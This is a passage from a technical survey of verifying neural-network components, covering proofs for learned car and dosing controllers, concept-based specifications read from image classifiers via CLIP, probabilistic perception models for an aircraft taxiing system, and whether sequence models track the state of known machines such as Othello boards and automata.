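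Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, found the same pattern in highway driving. Their envelope lets the car in front change speed at any time, and lets the controlled car's reaction time and braking power vary within limits. The network scores braking, idling and accelerating, and the software takes the action with the highest score. Since the envelope specifies an acceleration instead of scores, Prebet and colleagues wrote an intermediate controller that contains both, and proved in KeYmaera X that it refines the original envelope.

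For the first network, N3V returned 14,917 counterexample regions after 3.6 hours. Simulations that started from these regions produced 538 crashes in the standard driving environment, all of which the car could have avoided by braking. In a separate test, the car in front braked hard and the controlled car had only its minimum braking power. The controlled car crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs, although a safe controller could have avoided a crash from every starting state. The simulated traffic seldom brakes hard, so the network's training included almost no hard braking by the car in front.

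Prebet and colleagues then trained a second network, with two layers of 16 units, in traffic where emergency braking was common. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with a braking car in front. Verification still found 11,059 counterexample regions, and simulations started from those regions produced 4,852 crashes in the standard environment and 8,713 with a braking car in front.

The first network could still be made safe without retraining. The monitor formula that the verifier uses can also run in the car and check each action before the car takes it. One version replaces a forbidden action with a fallback such as braking, and another chooses the permitted action that the network rates highest. With either version, crashes in the hard-braking test fell from 996 to zero. Unlike a proof in advance, however, a monitor needs a safe fallback or at least one permitted alternative, and it may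 interfere so often that the learned behaviour is of little use.

### Later proofs and the size they reach

The same division of labour works outside transport. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) apply it to a network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood is too high. The network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons. They require that the current concentration plus the new dose's peak effect not exceed a limit. If the limit is 40 units and the current concentration is 25, the new dose may add at most 15 at its peak.

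For a given patient, that peak is a constant times the dose, so the condition is linear and the verifier Marabou can check it. A separate proof in the proof assistant Rocq shows by induction that the condition is enough for any number of doses, provided each dose has peaked before the next one. Vehicle, the specification language, connects the two parts.

In the published definitions, however, the total concentration includes only the doses that the controller has given. Any drug already in the blood at the start affects the choice of the first dose but is then left out of the calculation. The proof could probably be extended to include this drug, because its level only falls, but the theorem as stated does not cover it. Sirman and colleagues also did not evaluate how well the network treats patients, since they wanted to show only that a network can meet such a specification.

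An engineer can sometimes compute the envelope instead of specifying it by hand. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, calculate the reachable states step by step. If all the states reachable at one step lie within those of the step before, the calculation has found an invariant, and a controller that has been safe up to that point will stay safe indefinitely. If the controller fails, their ReachECO method looks for an earlier action to change. In the braking example, changing the action at 9.5 m would be too late, so the repair has to replace coasting with braking at 14.5 m. The method divides the inputs into a finite number of cells with one action each, so it can change the action in some cells without changing the others. It repaired unsafe controllers on three benchmarks, including cruise control.

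Another option is to learn a barrier function, which assigns each state a number whose sign marks out an invariant region. Verifying such functions used to be practical only for very small networks. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) reports verifying much larger ones, using linear bounds instead of an SMT solver. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) shows how to express such checks for α,β-CROWN, which won the recent verification competitions.

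Scale is still the main limitation. The largest networks in Teuber and colleagues' study had 270 ReLU units, far fewer than the image classifiers in the competitions. But the proofs for those classifiers cover small regions around individual images, whereas N3V covers a controller's full input range. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes scalability as the central obstacle for closed-loop verifiers. It combines branch and bound on the network with refinement of the physical model and reports significant improvements, but its guarantees cover a fixed number of time steps.

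### Assumptions about physics, arithmetic and sensors

The proof applies to the real vehicle only if the physical model describes that vehicle accurately. Suppose a wet road reduces full braking from 5 to 4 m/s². Stopping from 10 m/s then takes 12.5 m, so coasting for half a second is safe only at distances above 17.5 m, and a network that met the 15 m condition exactly could crash. The highway envelope handles this by using a guaranteed minimum braking power, but somebody still has to choose the right minimum. Mitsch recommends checking such assumptions at runtime by monitoring both the environment and the controller.

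The proof also has to model what each output does, even when the output has an obvious name. In the default configuration of the highway simulator, the action "brake" lowers a target speed by 5 m/s. If the car is travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20, "braking" changes the target to 15 and the car accelerates. Prebet and colleagues noticed that this contradicted the written specification and trained a new network whose actions set the acceleration directly. If they had kept the old action and modelled it as deceleration, they could have proved a dangerous controller safe.

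Simulator errors can make a correct proof look wrong. For the second highway network, Prebet and colleagues found 221 simulated crashes that happened even when the car made an emergency stop, which their theorem rules out. The simulator advances time in coarse steps, and these crashes disappeared with finer steps. In almost all cases, however, the crash that the network itself had caused remained.

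VerSAILLE's theorem also makes the usual assumption of exact real arithmetic. A deployed network rounds its calculations, so it could still leave the envelope. The controllers that Kresse and colleagues repair avoid this problem because they are digital circuits with an exact logical description. The vancomycin proof also depends on the code of the verifier, Marabou, because Rocq accepts Marabou's answer as an axiom. An error in Marabou would invalidate the final theorem without Rocq detecting it.

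The proof uses the true gap and speed, while the network receives measurements. If a sensor reads 1 m too high, a network that correctly coasts only when the gap exceeds 15 m will coast at a true gap of 14.5 m and crash in the same way as the faulty rule. Engineers who know the maximum error can include it in the envelope, here by requiring a measured gap of more than 16 m. This is much harder for a controller that works from camera images.

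## Translating hidden layers into the concepts of a specification

A cruise-control network receives the gap to the car ahead as a number, but an image classifier receives only pixels. An engineer may want the rule "if the picture contains wheels and metal, answer truck or car", but nobody knows how to write "contains wheels" as a formula over pixels, which is largely why people train networks for this task.

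One workaround is to use a second network in place of the missing formula. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) calls this a specification network. The rule refers to its output, so the meaning of "contains wheels" depends on what the second network learned. An ordinary verifier can check the rule, but it has to analyse both networks together.

The other way is to read the term from a hidden layer of the network under test, as a retrieve function would. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) built such a translation and used it in proofs.

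### A specification language for concepts

Mangal and colleagues divide an image classifier into an encoder, which turns the image into a vector, and a head, which turns that vector into a score for each class. The vector between them is the hidden state to translate. Their language, Con_spec, has two basic predicates:

```
predict(x, c)        the network assigns image x to class c
>(x, con1, con2)     concept con1 is more strongly present in x than con2
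```

The second is called the strength predicate. Engineers can combine both with "and", "or" and "not", for example to require that if the network answers "truck", then wheels > ears. Because the strength predicate only compares two concepts, engineers don't have to set a threshold for when a concept counts as present. The language also defines "x contains wheels", which means wheels score higher than every other concept on a list. In practice, the list holds concepts irrelevant to the image, such as ears and wings.

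The scores come from a concept map, which assigns each concept a function from images to numbers. Whether a network satisfies a Con_spec rule depends on the stated set of inputs and on the concept map, which affects what the rule means.

### Borrowing the meaning of words from CLIP

Mangal and colleagues build a concept map using CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on captioned images. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce vectors in the same space. Training makes the vectors of an image and its caption point in similar directions. Mangal and colleagues represent "metallic" by averaging the text vectors of dozens of captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object". An image's score for "metallic" is the cosine of the angle between its vector and this average, so nobody has to label images by hand.

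This works for CLIP's own vectors, but the network under test is a different one, a ResNet18. Earlier work by Moayeri and colleagues had found that an affine map, which multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector, can link the two spaces. Mangal and colleagues choose the matrix M and the vector d to make this approximation as close as possible on the training images:

```
M · (ResNet vector of x) + d   ≈   CLIP vector of x
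```

The concept map for the ResNet applies the affine map and then computes the cosine. The alignment is faithful if some map makes the two sides equal for every possible image. In that case, either model's encoder can supply the vector without changing the result.

The paper's main theorem makes the check computationally feasible by showing that the network satisfies a rule on a set of images exactly when the head satisfies it on the hidden vectors those images produce. This holds because both predicates depend on the image only through its hidden vector. The head computes the class from that vector, and the affine map and the cosine give the concept scores. The verifier can therefore leave out both image encoders, which contain nearly all the parameters. The theorem doesn't require faithful alignment, because it takes the concept map as given.

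### What the solver could prove

The experiment used RIVAL10, a set of 26,000 photographs in ten classes, with labels for 18 attributes such as wheels, ears and metallic. Mangal and colleagues counted an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images had it. Trucks have six relevant attributes and twelve irrelevant ones, and pairing each relevant attribute with each irrelevant one gives 72 strength predicates, such as wheels > wings. The ten classes have 522 such predicates in total.

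The ResNet classified 96.73% of the test images correctly. On those images, the affine map accounted for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors (R² = 0.786).

For the proofs, they kept only the predicates that held on more than 95% of the training images. They then checked rules of the form "if the network answers truck, then wheels > ears" by searching for a hidden vector that breaks the rule. The ResNet's head is a single linear layer, so "answers truck" is a set of linear conditions. The comparison of cosines looks harder because a cosine divides by the length of the vector. But both sides divide by the same length, so it cancels. With z for the translated vector and q₁ and q₂ for the two concept vectors:

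```
z·q₁ / (|z| |q₁|)  >  z·q₂ / (|z| |q₂|)

becomes      z·q₁ / |q₁|  >  z·q₂ / |q₂|
```

The remaining problem is a linear program, which a standard solver handles in seconds. The solver also returns ε, the largest amount by which any vector in the region violates the rule.

Choosing the region was the difficult part, because most possible pixel arrays are noise and nobody has an exact description of the hidden vectors that realistic photographs produce. Mangal and colleagues therefore used boxes, which bound each coordinate of the hidden vector by its smallest and largest values on a group of images.

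Suppose the hidden vector has two coordinates, the first measuring wheels and the second ears, and the head outputs "truck" if twice the first exceeds the second. Three photographs of trucks produce (1, 0), (3, 2) and (5, 4), so wheels > ears holds for all three. The smallest box around these points spans 1 to 5 for wheels and 0 to 4 for ears. It also contains (3, 4), where the head outputs "truck" because 6 > 4, but wheels > ears is false. The solver reports this point as a counterexample, although perhaps no photograph would ever produce it.

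They tried three kinds of box for each class:

- A₁ covers all the images that the network assigns to the class.
- A₂ covers only those it assigns correctly.
- A₃ divides the images into groups with similar activation patterns and gives each group its own box, which made 11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars.

Violations were smaller with A₂ than with A₁ for every rule, and generally smaller still with A₃. For trucks, "rectangular > patterned" came closest to holding throughout A₁, while "wheels > coloured eyes" had large violations. Two truck boxes and one car box had no violations, but each contained only one vector.

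Mangal and colleagues also tested CLIP itself as the classifier, with boxes centred on the average vector for each class. The solver found a counterexample to every rule. The violation was about 0.3 when the box extended a quarter of a standard deviation in each direction, and about 6 when it extended two standard deviations. They conclude that the properties hold only in small regions, as with proofs of local robustness, and that many violations come from noise in the boxes.

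Shrinking the boxes removes false alarms, as the abstraction refinement loop of Clarke and colleagues does, but unlike that loop, it can also exclude real behaviour. A box drawn around sample images can leave out the vector of the next photograph, and a proof for the box does not cover that photograph.

### The concept map judged as a retrieve function

In the machine room example, the specification was about the outputs, so the retrieve function only had to satisfy the proof rules. It didn't matter whether a list "really" means a set of people. But the word "wheels" is supposed to refer to wheels in the photograph, and no step of the proof checks that it does.

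Suppose the encoder turns a photograph of a truck into a vector typical of cats. The concept map then scores ears above wheels, and the head outputs "cat". The rule "if cat, then ears > wheels" holds, although the answer is wrong. Leaving the encoder out makes the proof fast, but the proof then cannot detect this kind of error.

The rules that Mangal and colleagues report also state what must be true of the concepts given the network's answer, so they test whether the network answers "truck" for suitable reasons. The result rule of data refinement instead states which outputs are permitted given the abstract state. Con_spec can express that kind of rule too, for example "if the image contains ears, do not answer 'truck'".

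The evidence for the concept map is statistical. On the test images, the expected predicates for trucks and cars held at consistently high rates, except the truck predicates involving the concept "text". This is good evidence about typical photographs, but a proof covers every vector in a box, including vectors unlike any produced by the test images.

Mangal and colleagues also show two photographs for which the alignment fails. One shows a plane, which CLIP classifies correctly but the ResNet classifies as a ship. When they translate the ResNet's vector into CLIP's space and classify it there, the result is still "ship". The other shows a ship, and both the ResNet and its translated vector give "frog".

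They reply that any concept map needs statistical validation, so they can validate the combined map directly without assuming that the alignment is faithful. They would also restrict proofs to concepts that CLIP represents well, and they expect larger models to provide better maps.

The first part of this reply is stronger than it may look, because a retrieve function should describe what the ResNet's vector represents, not what is in the photograph. Since the ResNet answered "ship", the translation may have been correct for the plane. But then a disagreement with CLIP could come from either a bad translation or a bad encoder, and accuracy on test images does not show which.

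In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) assume the map is good and use it to locate faults. They attribute an error to the encoder if CLIP assigns the translated vector a different class from the one it assigns the image directly, and to the head otherwise. By this test, about 40% of ordinary misclassifications came from the encoder, compared with 90% of those caused by adversarial changes to the image. They also use the concept scores as a check while the network is running, which detected about 80% of both kinds of error. Finding out whether the network itself uses the direction labelled "wheels" would require changing the hidden state and observing the output.

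In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) criticise the reliance on CLIP because its terms, such as "circle" and "octagon", can be ambiguous or imprecise. They also object to reading every concept from one layer, since simple visual concepts may be clearest in earlier layers. Instead, they train a small linear classifier for each concept on labelled images and attach it to a suitable layer. They then search for tiny changes to an image that break a rule such as "if it is not octagonal, it is not a stop sign". Such a change can leave the answer "stop sign" intact while the octagon classifier no longer detects an octagon, so a translation can be as fragile as the network's output.

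### Rules learned from activations

In *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Lungeanu and colleagues, 2023), researchers at NASA and their collaborators proposed extracting features that people understand from a network's activations, using labels but no second model. The method runs the network on images labelled by whether a feature is present, records the activations and trains a decision tree to predict the label. Each path through the tree that ends in a group of images with the same label becomes a rule. For example, if unit 15 of layer 2 is at most 0.68 and unit 9 is at most 0.34, the feature is present.

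A rule's precision is the share of images matching it that really have the feature. Its recall is the share of images with the feature that match the rule. Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, repeated the study on two new data sets and compared the averages on test images:

| Task | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet (position of a taxiing aircraft) | 76.65% | 61.88% |
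| YOLOv4-Tiny (objects on the road) | 74.25% | 32.13% |
| Handwritten digits | 99.63% | 60.30% |
| Lymphoma images | 99.37% | 46.08% |

The rule for "pedestrian present" had a precision of 70% and a recall of 35%, so it missed about two thirds of the images with pedestrians.

The new study's much higher precision comes partly from its choice of features. For the digits, every feature was a digit or a group of digits, such as "line" for 1, 4 and 7, and the network had already been trained to separate these. The lymphoma data had no labels for the small image patches, so Formica and colleagues kept the patches that a published network classified with a score above 95%, and tested a network from the same publication. A pedestrian is a harder case because the label is independent of the network's answer.

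*Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (Formica, Zanenga and colleagues, 2026) combines several rules for the same feature. This raised recall on test images by about 26% for digits and 31% for lymphoma, while precision fell by less than 1%.

A solver can prove some rules of this kind, but only when the condition and the conclusion both refer to things the network computes. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that learns activation rules for a network's answers and passes them to the verifier Marabou. One rule stated that a pattern in a layer of ten units leads to the answer "5". Marabou proved it in 15 seconds for inputs and activations within the ranges seen on the matching training images. For a rule about "2", Marabou ruled out six of the nine other digits and ran out of time on the remaining three. A solver cannot prove in the same way that a pattern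 means a pedestrian is present, because "pedestrian" appears only in the labels.

A pattern can be useful in a proof even if it has no meaning. To show that every input satisfying A leads to an output satisfying B, an engineer can prove that A leads to the pattern and that the pattern leads to B. Each proof then covers only part of the network.

*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) goes further and uses the pattern itself as the specification. Its motivation is that the usual robustness proofs cover only small changes to one reference image. In the verification competition, the permitted change per pixel is usually below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the paper's example, the training image of a "1" closest to the reference image differs from it by 0.53, so a robustness proof for one does not cover the other.

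Their pattern marks each hidden unit as active, inactive or free. A unit counts as active for the digit 1 if, say, 99% of the images of a 1 activate it. If a verifier proves that every input with this pattern receives the answer "1", the proof covers many images with very different pixel values. To make the pattern cover more inputs, one of their algorithms frees the units one at a time and keeps each change only if the proof still succeeds. The resulting patterns fix far fewer units and enlarge the verifiable region by several orders of magnitude. For VGG-19, a large image classifier, they could only estimate such patterns, because verifiers cannot handle a network that large.

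Geng and colleagues suggest that a pattern covering all the data in a class could serve as a machine-checkable definition of the class. But this definition comes from the same network it would be used to check. If the network has learned to treat some badly written 7s as 1s, those 7s may match the pattern for 1, and a proof that uses the pattern will confirm the wrong answer. A hand-written specification can expose such an error because somebody wrote it without looking at the network.

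### When people choose the encoding

The translation is much easier to prove correct at a network's inputs and outputs, where an engineer decides what each number means. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the component as three functions applied in sequence. An embedding function e turns a quantity in the real problem into the network's input, the network f computes an output, and an unembedding function u turns that output back into an answer. The proof first establishes a property of f stated in terms of its vectors, then uses it to show that the combination of e, f and u has the intended property, and from that concludes that the larger program does too.

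*Vehicle* (2024) presents a language in which the engineer writes the rule in ordinary units and includes the embedding function e in the specification. Suppose a network receives gaps of 0 to 100 m scaled to numbers from 0 to 1. The engineer writes "if the gap is below 15 m, brake" and defines e as division by 100. The compiler can then derive that the verifier must check inputs below 0.15. It also produces versions for training and verification from the same text, and exports the verified specification to a proof assistant. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) extends this to the user's preferred proof assistant.

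Vehicle can do this because somebody knows the formula for e. For a camera, e would have to describe how a road scene becomes pixels in any weather and light. No engineer chose an encoding for a hidden layer, so Mangal and colleagues had to fit one to data.

### Measuring perception instead of translating it

Another option is to treat the network as a black box and measure how often its estimates are wrong. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for TaxiNet, which Boeing developed for an experimental system that keeps aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet takes a camera image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and turn no more than 35 degrees away from it.

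They divided the distance into five ranges and the heading into three, and compared TaxiNet's estimates with the truth on 11,108 images. These are the results for the heading:

| True heading | Estimate: straight | Estimate: left | Estimate: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The percentages replace the camera and the network in a Markov chain, a model in which each step has fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. Simple rules describe the controller and the aircraft's movement. Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line but heading right. TaxiNet estimates the position correctly with probability 0.842 and gives the heading as left with probability 0.107. The model treats the two estimates as independent, so the probability of both is 0.842 × 0.107, or about 9%. The controller then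 turns further right, and the aircraft exceeds the limit. The model checker PRISM adds up the probabilities of all such paths, which took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps.

The table stays the same size however large the network is, so this method can handle networks that are too large for a proof about the weights. But it gives a probability of failure instead of a guarantee for every run, and that probability is only as accurate as the table. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are representative and that conditions do not change. They also calculated confidence intervals to account for the limited number of images, but could not get beyond four steps in two hours.

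They reduced the risk with activation rules that predict when TaxiNet is likely to be wrong. If an image matches a rule, the system takes another picture, and after a set number of failures it stops. About 82% of the images matched no rule, and heading accuracy on these was 76%, compared with 70% overall. In the model, each new picture has the same chance of passing, so three failures in a row have a probability of 0.179³, or about 0.6%. The probability on a real taxiway is probably higher, because glare that spoils one picture is likely to spoil the next.

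Changing light also affects the table. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* reports that TaxiNet classifies the heading correctly on 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones. A single table would average the two and describe neither condition well. The study therefore uses a separate table for each condition and derives bounds on the probability of failure that hold whatever order the conditions occur in.

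*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) warns that a model of perception fitted to data may not be conservative, so a verifier could approve an unsafe system. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) replace each probability in the table with an interval and calculate the worst case within all the intervals. When the system moves to a new environment, they collect new data and estimate how likely the true probabilities there are to lie inside the intervals. They can then state, for example, with 95% confidence that the system is safe with a probability of at least 99%. If the new environment differs too much from the old one, the confidence falls, and the engineer knows that the old analysis no longer applies.

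## Whether sequence models track the state of a known machine

Many tasks have an abstract state that is easy to define, unlike "wheels", which nobody can define exactly in terms of pixels. The rules of a board game determine the position after any series of moves, and a street map determines where a taxi is after any series of turns. If a network reads these moves or turns one at a time, an engineer can compare its hidden state with the state of a known machine after each one. Among learned components, such networks are the closest to the programs that Hoare and Jones wrote about.

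Let h be the hidden state, step(h, x) the hidden state after event x, and δ(q, x) the state that the machine enters from state q. For a deterministic machine, the result rule becomes an equation:

```
retr(step(h, x)) = δ(retr(h), x)
```

Updating the model's state h and then translating it must give the same machine state as translating h and then updating the machine. This must hold for every event the machine permits and every h that satisfies the invariant. If the initial states and the outputs also match, induction extends the result to sequences of every length.

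### A counter that drifts

Suppose a recurrent network has to count the people in the machine room. Its hidden state is a single number h, initially 0. After training, it adds 0.98 to h when somebody enters and subtracts 0.98 when somebody leaves, instead of the ideal 1. The network outputs h rounded to the nearest whole number, and rounding is also the retrieve function.

| People in the room | h | Reported number |
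|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 20 | 19.60 | 20 |
| 24 | 23.52 | 24 |
| 25 | 24.50 | 24 or 25 (a tie) |
| 26 | 25.48 | 25 |

The error is 0.02 for each person in the room, and that person's share disappears when they leave. Even a test with a million events therefore finds nothing wrong if the room never holds more than 20 people.

The result rule traces the fault to a single step. After 25 people, h is 24.5, which correctly translates to 25 if ties round up. One more person brings h to 25.48, which still translates to 25, but the machine is now at 26.

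If the building admits at most 24 people, the network is correct. The invariant is that h equals 0.98 times a whole number from 0 to 24. Without this invariant, the rule would fail even for small values of h. For example, 0.51 translates to 1, and so does 1.49, the value after one more entry. The invariant excludes 0.51, which the network never reaches.

A different retrieve function divides h by 0.98 before rounding. In exact arithmetic, it gives the right count for any number of people, and the updates always agree. But the network still outputs 25 when this function gives 26, so the output violates the specification, and no other retrieve function can fix that. If the network only had to output whether the room is empty, it could test whether h is below 0.5. That output would be correct for any number of people, which can be proved using the second retrieve function.

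### Decoding a state and updating it

Researchers usually look for a tracked state by training a probe, a small model that predicts the state from the hidden vector. In the counting example, a probe could score 100% on every test with up to 20 people.

A probe that was right after every possible history would establish the result rule for all reachable hidden states. A high score on a sample of histories is much weaker evidence, because the updates may fail in situations the sample left out. The probe may also compute part of the answer itself. If the hidden state only stored the list of events, a powerful enough probe could count the people from that list, even if the list had no effect on the network's output. Researchers therefore also edit the hidden state and check whether the output changes accordingly.

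### Automata from recurrent networks

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried to find the finite automaton that a trained network follows when it accepts or rejects strings of symbols. They used L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton by asking whether particular strings are acceptable and whether a proposed automaton is correct. Running the network on a string answers the first kind of question, but the second is much harder to answer because there are infinitely many strings.

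Weiss and colleagues look for errors in a proposed automaton by dividing the space of hidden vectors into regions and treating each region as one state of a coarse model. They start with a single region and explore the coarse model and the automaton side by side. When the two disagree about a string, running the network on it shows which is wrong. If the automaton is wrong, they return the string to L* as a counterexample. If the coarse model is wrong, one of its regions contains hidden vectors that lead to different behaviour, and they use a standard classifier to split that region. Clarke and colleagues used the same abstraction refinement loop on the traffic light.

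The method recovered the exact target automaton in 36 of 54 experiments with networks trained on randomly generated automata. An older method, which divides each dimension of the hidden space into equal intervals in advance, often produced more than 60,000 states and did not finish within 1,000 seconds.

The method also found faults that ordinary tests had missed. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses, with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that the network wrongly accepted "25.net". Random sampling found no such error in 400 seconds.

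Weiss and colleagues found a real counterpart of the drifting counter in networks trained to accept strings in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one, with up to 11 levels of nesting. Each automaton L* proposed was correct up to some nesting depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one. The search then found an unbalanced string that a network accepted, even though that network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly.

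Each final region corresponds to one state of the automaton, so the regions provide a candidate retrieve function. But the coarse model takes each region's transitions from a single hidden vector, and other vectors in the region may have different transitions. Weiss and colleagues therefore point out that agreement between the automaton and the coarse model does not prove that the automaton matches the network. In one experiment, the process stopped at a two-state automaton that described the network badly.

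### Programs from hidden states

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) turned the hidden states of recurrent networks into readable code. For each task, they searched for the smallest network with perfect test accuracy and looked for a pattern in its hidden vectors. Sometimes the vectors formed 2, 4 or 8 tight clusters, which they read as one, two or three bits. In other cases, the vectors lay on a regular grid, which suggested whole numbers. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 differ by multiples of 1.5, so they can represent 1, 2, 4 and 5, scaled by 1.5 and offset by 0.2. On the drifting counter, the same calculation would give a spacing of 0.98, and therefore the better retrieve function.

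Once each hidden vector has a translation, the network's updates can be written as a table of symbols. The method searches for the shortest formulas that fit the table and inserts them into a Python program. This approach solved 32 of 62 tasks. In the network for adding binary numbers, the hidden vectors formed four clusters, one for each combination of output bit and carry bit. The resulting program used the method taught in school, carrying from each column to the next.

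Some failures came from noise, which put a few wrong entries into the table. Others came from networks that seemed to store continuous quantities, for example to decide which number had occurred most often. Such a network may still be correct, but its hidden states don't form the clusters or grids that the method requires.

Michaud and colleagues used the program verifier Dafny to prove that the extracted program correctly adds any two binary numbers, but their proof does not cover the network itself. To extend it to the network, someone would have to put a small region around each of the four clusters and prove that, for each pair of input bits, every vector in the region moves to the correct next region. With four clusters and four possible pairs, there are 16 properties to prove, all of a kind that existing network verifiers can check. If all 16 proofs succeeded, and the initial state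 and outputs were also right, the network would be correct for numbers of any length.

### Board positions in a transformer

At each position, a transformer can look up activations from all earlier positions, so no function step(h, x) computes the next hidden state from the latest one alone. An engineer could treat all the stored activations as the concrete state, but that state grows with every event.

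A transformer can find the right state without going through the events in order. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied models that work out the order of a set of objects after a series of swaps. The models consistently learned one of two mechanisms. One resembles an associative scan, which combines neighbouring events into blocks and then repeatedly combines the blocks, so eight swaps take three rounds instead of eight steps. The other first rules out some answers by checking whether the overall rearrangement is odd or even, and then applies a scan. In a scan, an intermediate vector represents the effect of a block of events rather than the state after one of them, so the result rule must require that combining two vectors gives a vector for their combined effect.

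The best-known experiments on state tracking use the board game Othello, in which players place discs and flip the opponent's discs that lie between their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random legal games, giving it the list of moves but not the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. A nonlinear probe on its activations classified squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for a network with random weights.

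They then edited the activations so that the probe decoded a different board, and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on that board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach.

Linear probes had done poorly in that study, with error rates above 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the probes had used unsuitable labels. The network represents each disc as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. With these labels, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy, and adding a vector to the network's activations was enough to change its representation of a square. A failed search for a retrieve function may therefore mean only that the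 abstract state is defined in unsuitable terms.

At 99.6% accuracy per square, the translation would get all 64 squares right only about 77% of the time if errors were independent across squares. Nanda and colleagues also found that, late in the game, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than it computes the complete board. It probably has simpler methods for nearly full boards, although editing its representation of the board still changes its moves at that stage.

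In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the study with seven language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and found the same basic result. They report up to 99% accuracy in linking the models' features to the board without supervision, and the features were very similar across models.

### When the machine's state is uncertain

The moves in Othello determine the board, but in other tasks the observations leave several states possible. The best abstract state is then a probability for each of them, called a belief state. Suppose a machine produces 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats this forever. An observer who joins at an unknown point gives each of the three stages a probability of 1/3. If the first symbol is 1, it was either the fixed 1 or the random bit. The random bit is 1 only half the time, so the fixed 1 is twice as likely,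 with a probability of 2/3. After a second 1, the observer knows the machine's stage, because two 1s in a row can only be the fixed 1 followed by the random bit.

In general, let η be the row of probabilities before symbol x, and let the matrix T contain the probability of producing x and moving from each state to each other state. The new belief is:

```
η′ = ηT / (sum of the entries of ηT)
```

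In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from such machines and fitted a linear map from the activations to the correct beliefs. For one machine with three states, the correct beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle, and the map recovered it. The fractal also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, but disappeared when they shuffled the pairing between inputs and beliefs.

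In a second machine, many beliefs lead to the same prediction for the next symbol, so a network could predict that symbol without distinguishing them. The distances between activations still matched the distances between beliefs closely (R² = 0.95), and matched the differences in next-symbol predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). Shai and colleagues had to combine the activations from all layers to recover these beliefs.

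This is strong evidence that the beliefs can be decoded, at least for machines with three to five states. Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the network performs the formula's updates. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) finds that it performs a modified version of them. The formula processes symbols in order, while attention processes them in parallel, so the learned representation differs from the ideal one in predictable ways. The exact result rule would therefore fail for these networks, and a proof would need to bound the difference.

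### Same state, same future

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests, without looking inside a network, whether it tracks state. Two sequences of events that lead to the same state should allow the same continuations, and if they lead to different states, some continuation should be legal after one but not the other. Jones's test for bias in a specification uses the same idea.

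Vafa and colleagues explain why checking only the next move is not enough. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until every column is full. A model that picks a column at random uses no information about the board, but its moves are legal in more than 99% of states because columns are rarely full.

Their main experiment used directions for taxi rides through Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each model received a starting point, a destination and the turns so far, and had to predict the next turn. They trained models on shortest routes, on shortest routes with simulated traffic, and on random walks:

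| Training routes | Legal next turn | Position decoded | Same state treated alike | Different states told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The first column is rounded, and no model was perfect. The last column gives the share of distinguishing continuations that the model also distinguished. In the test for treating a state alike, the model fails on a pair of routes if even one of the 30 continuations it generates after the first route contains a turn that it gives a probability below 1% after the second. A score of 0.50 therefore doesn't mean that half the continuations were wrong.

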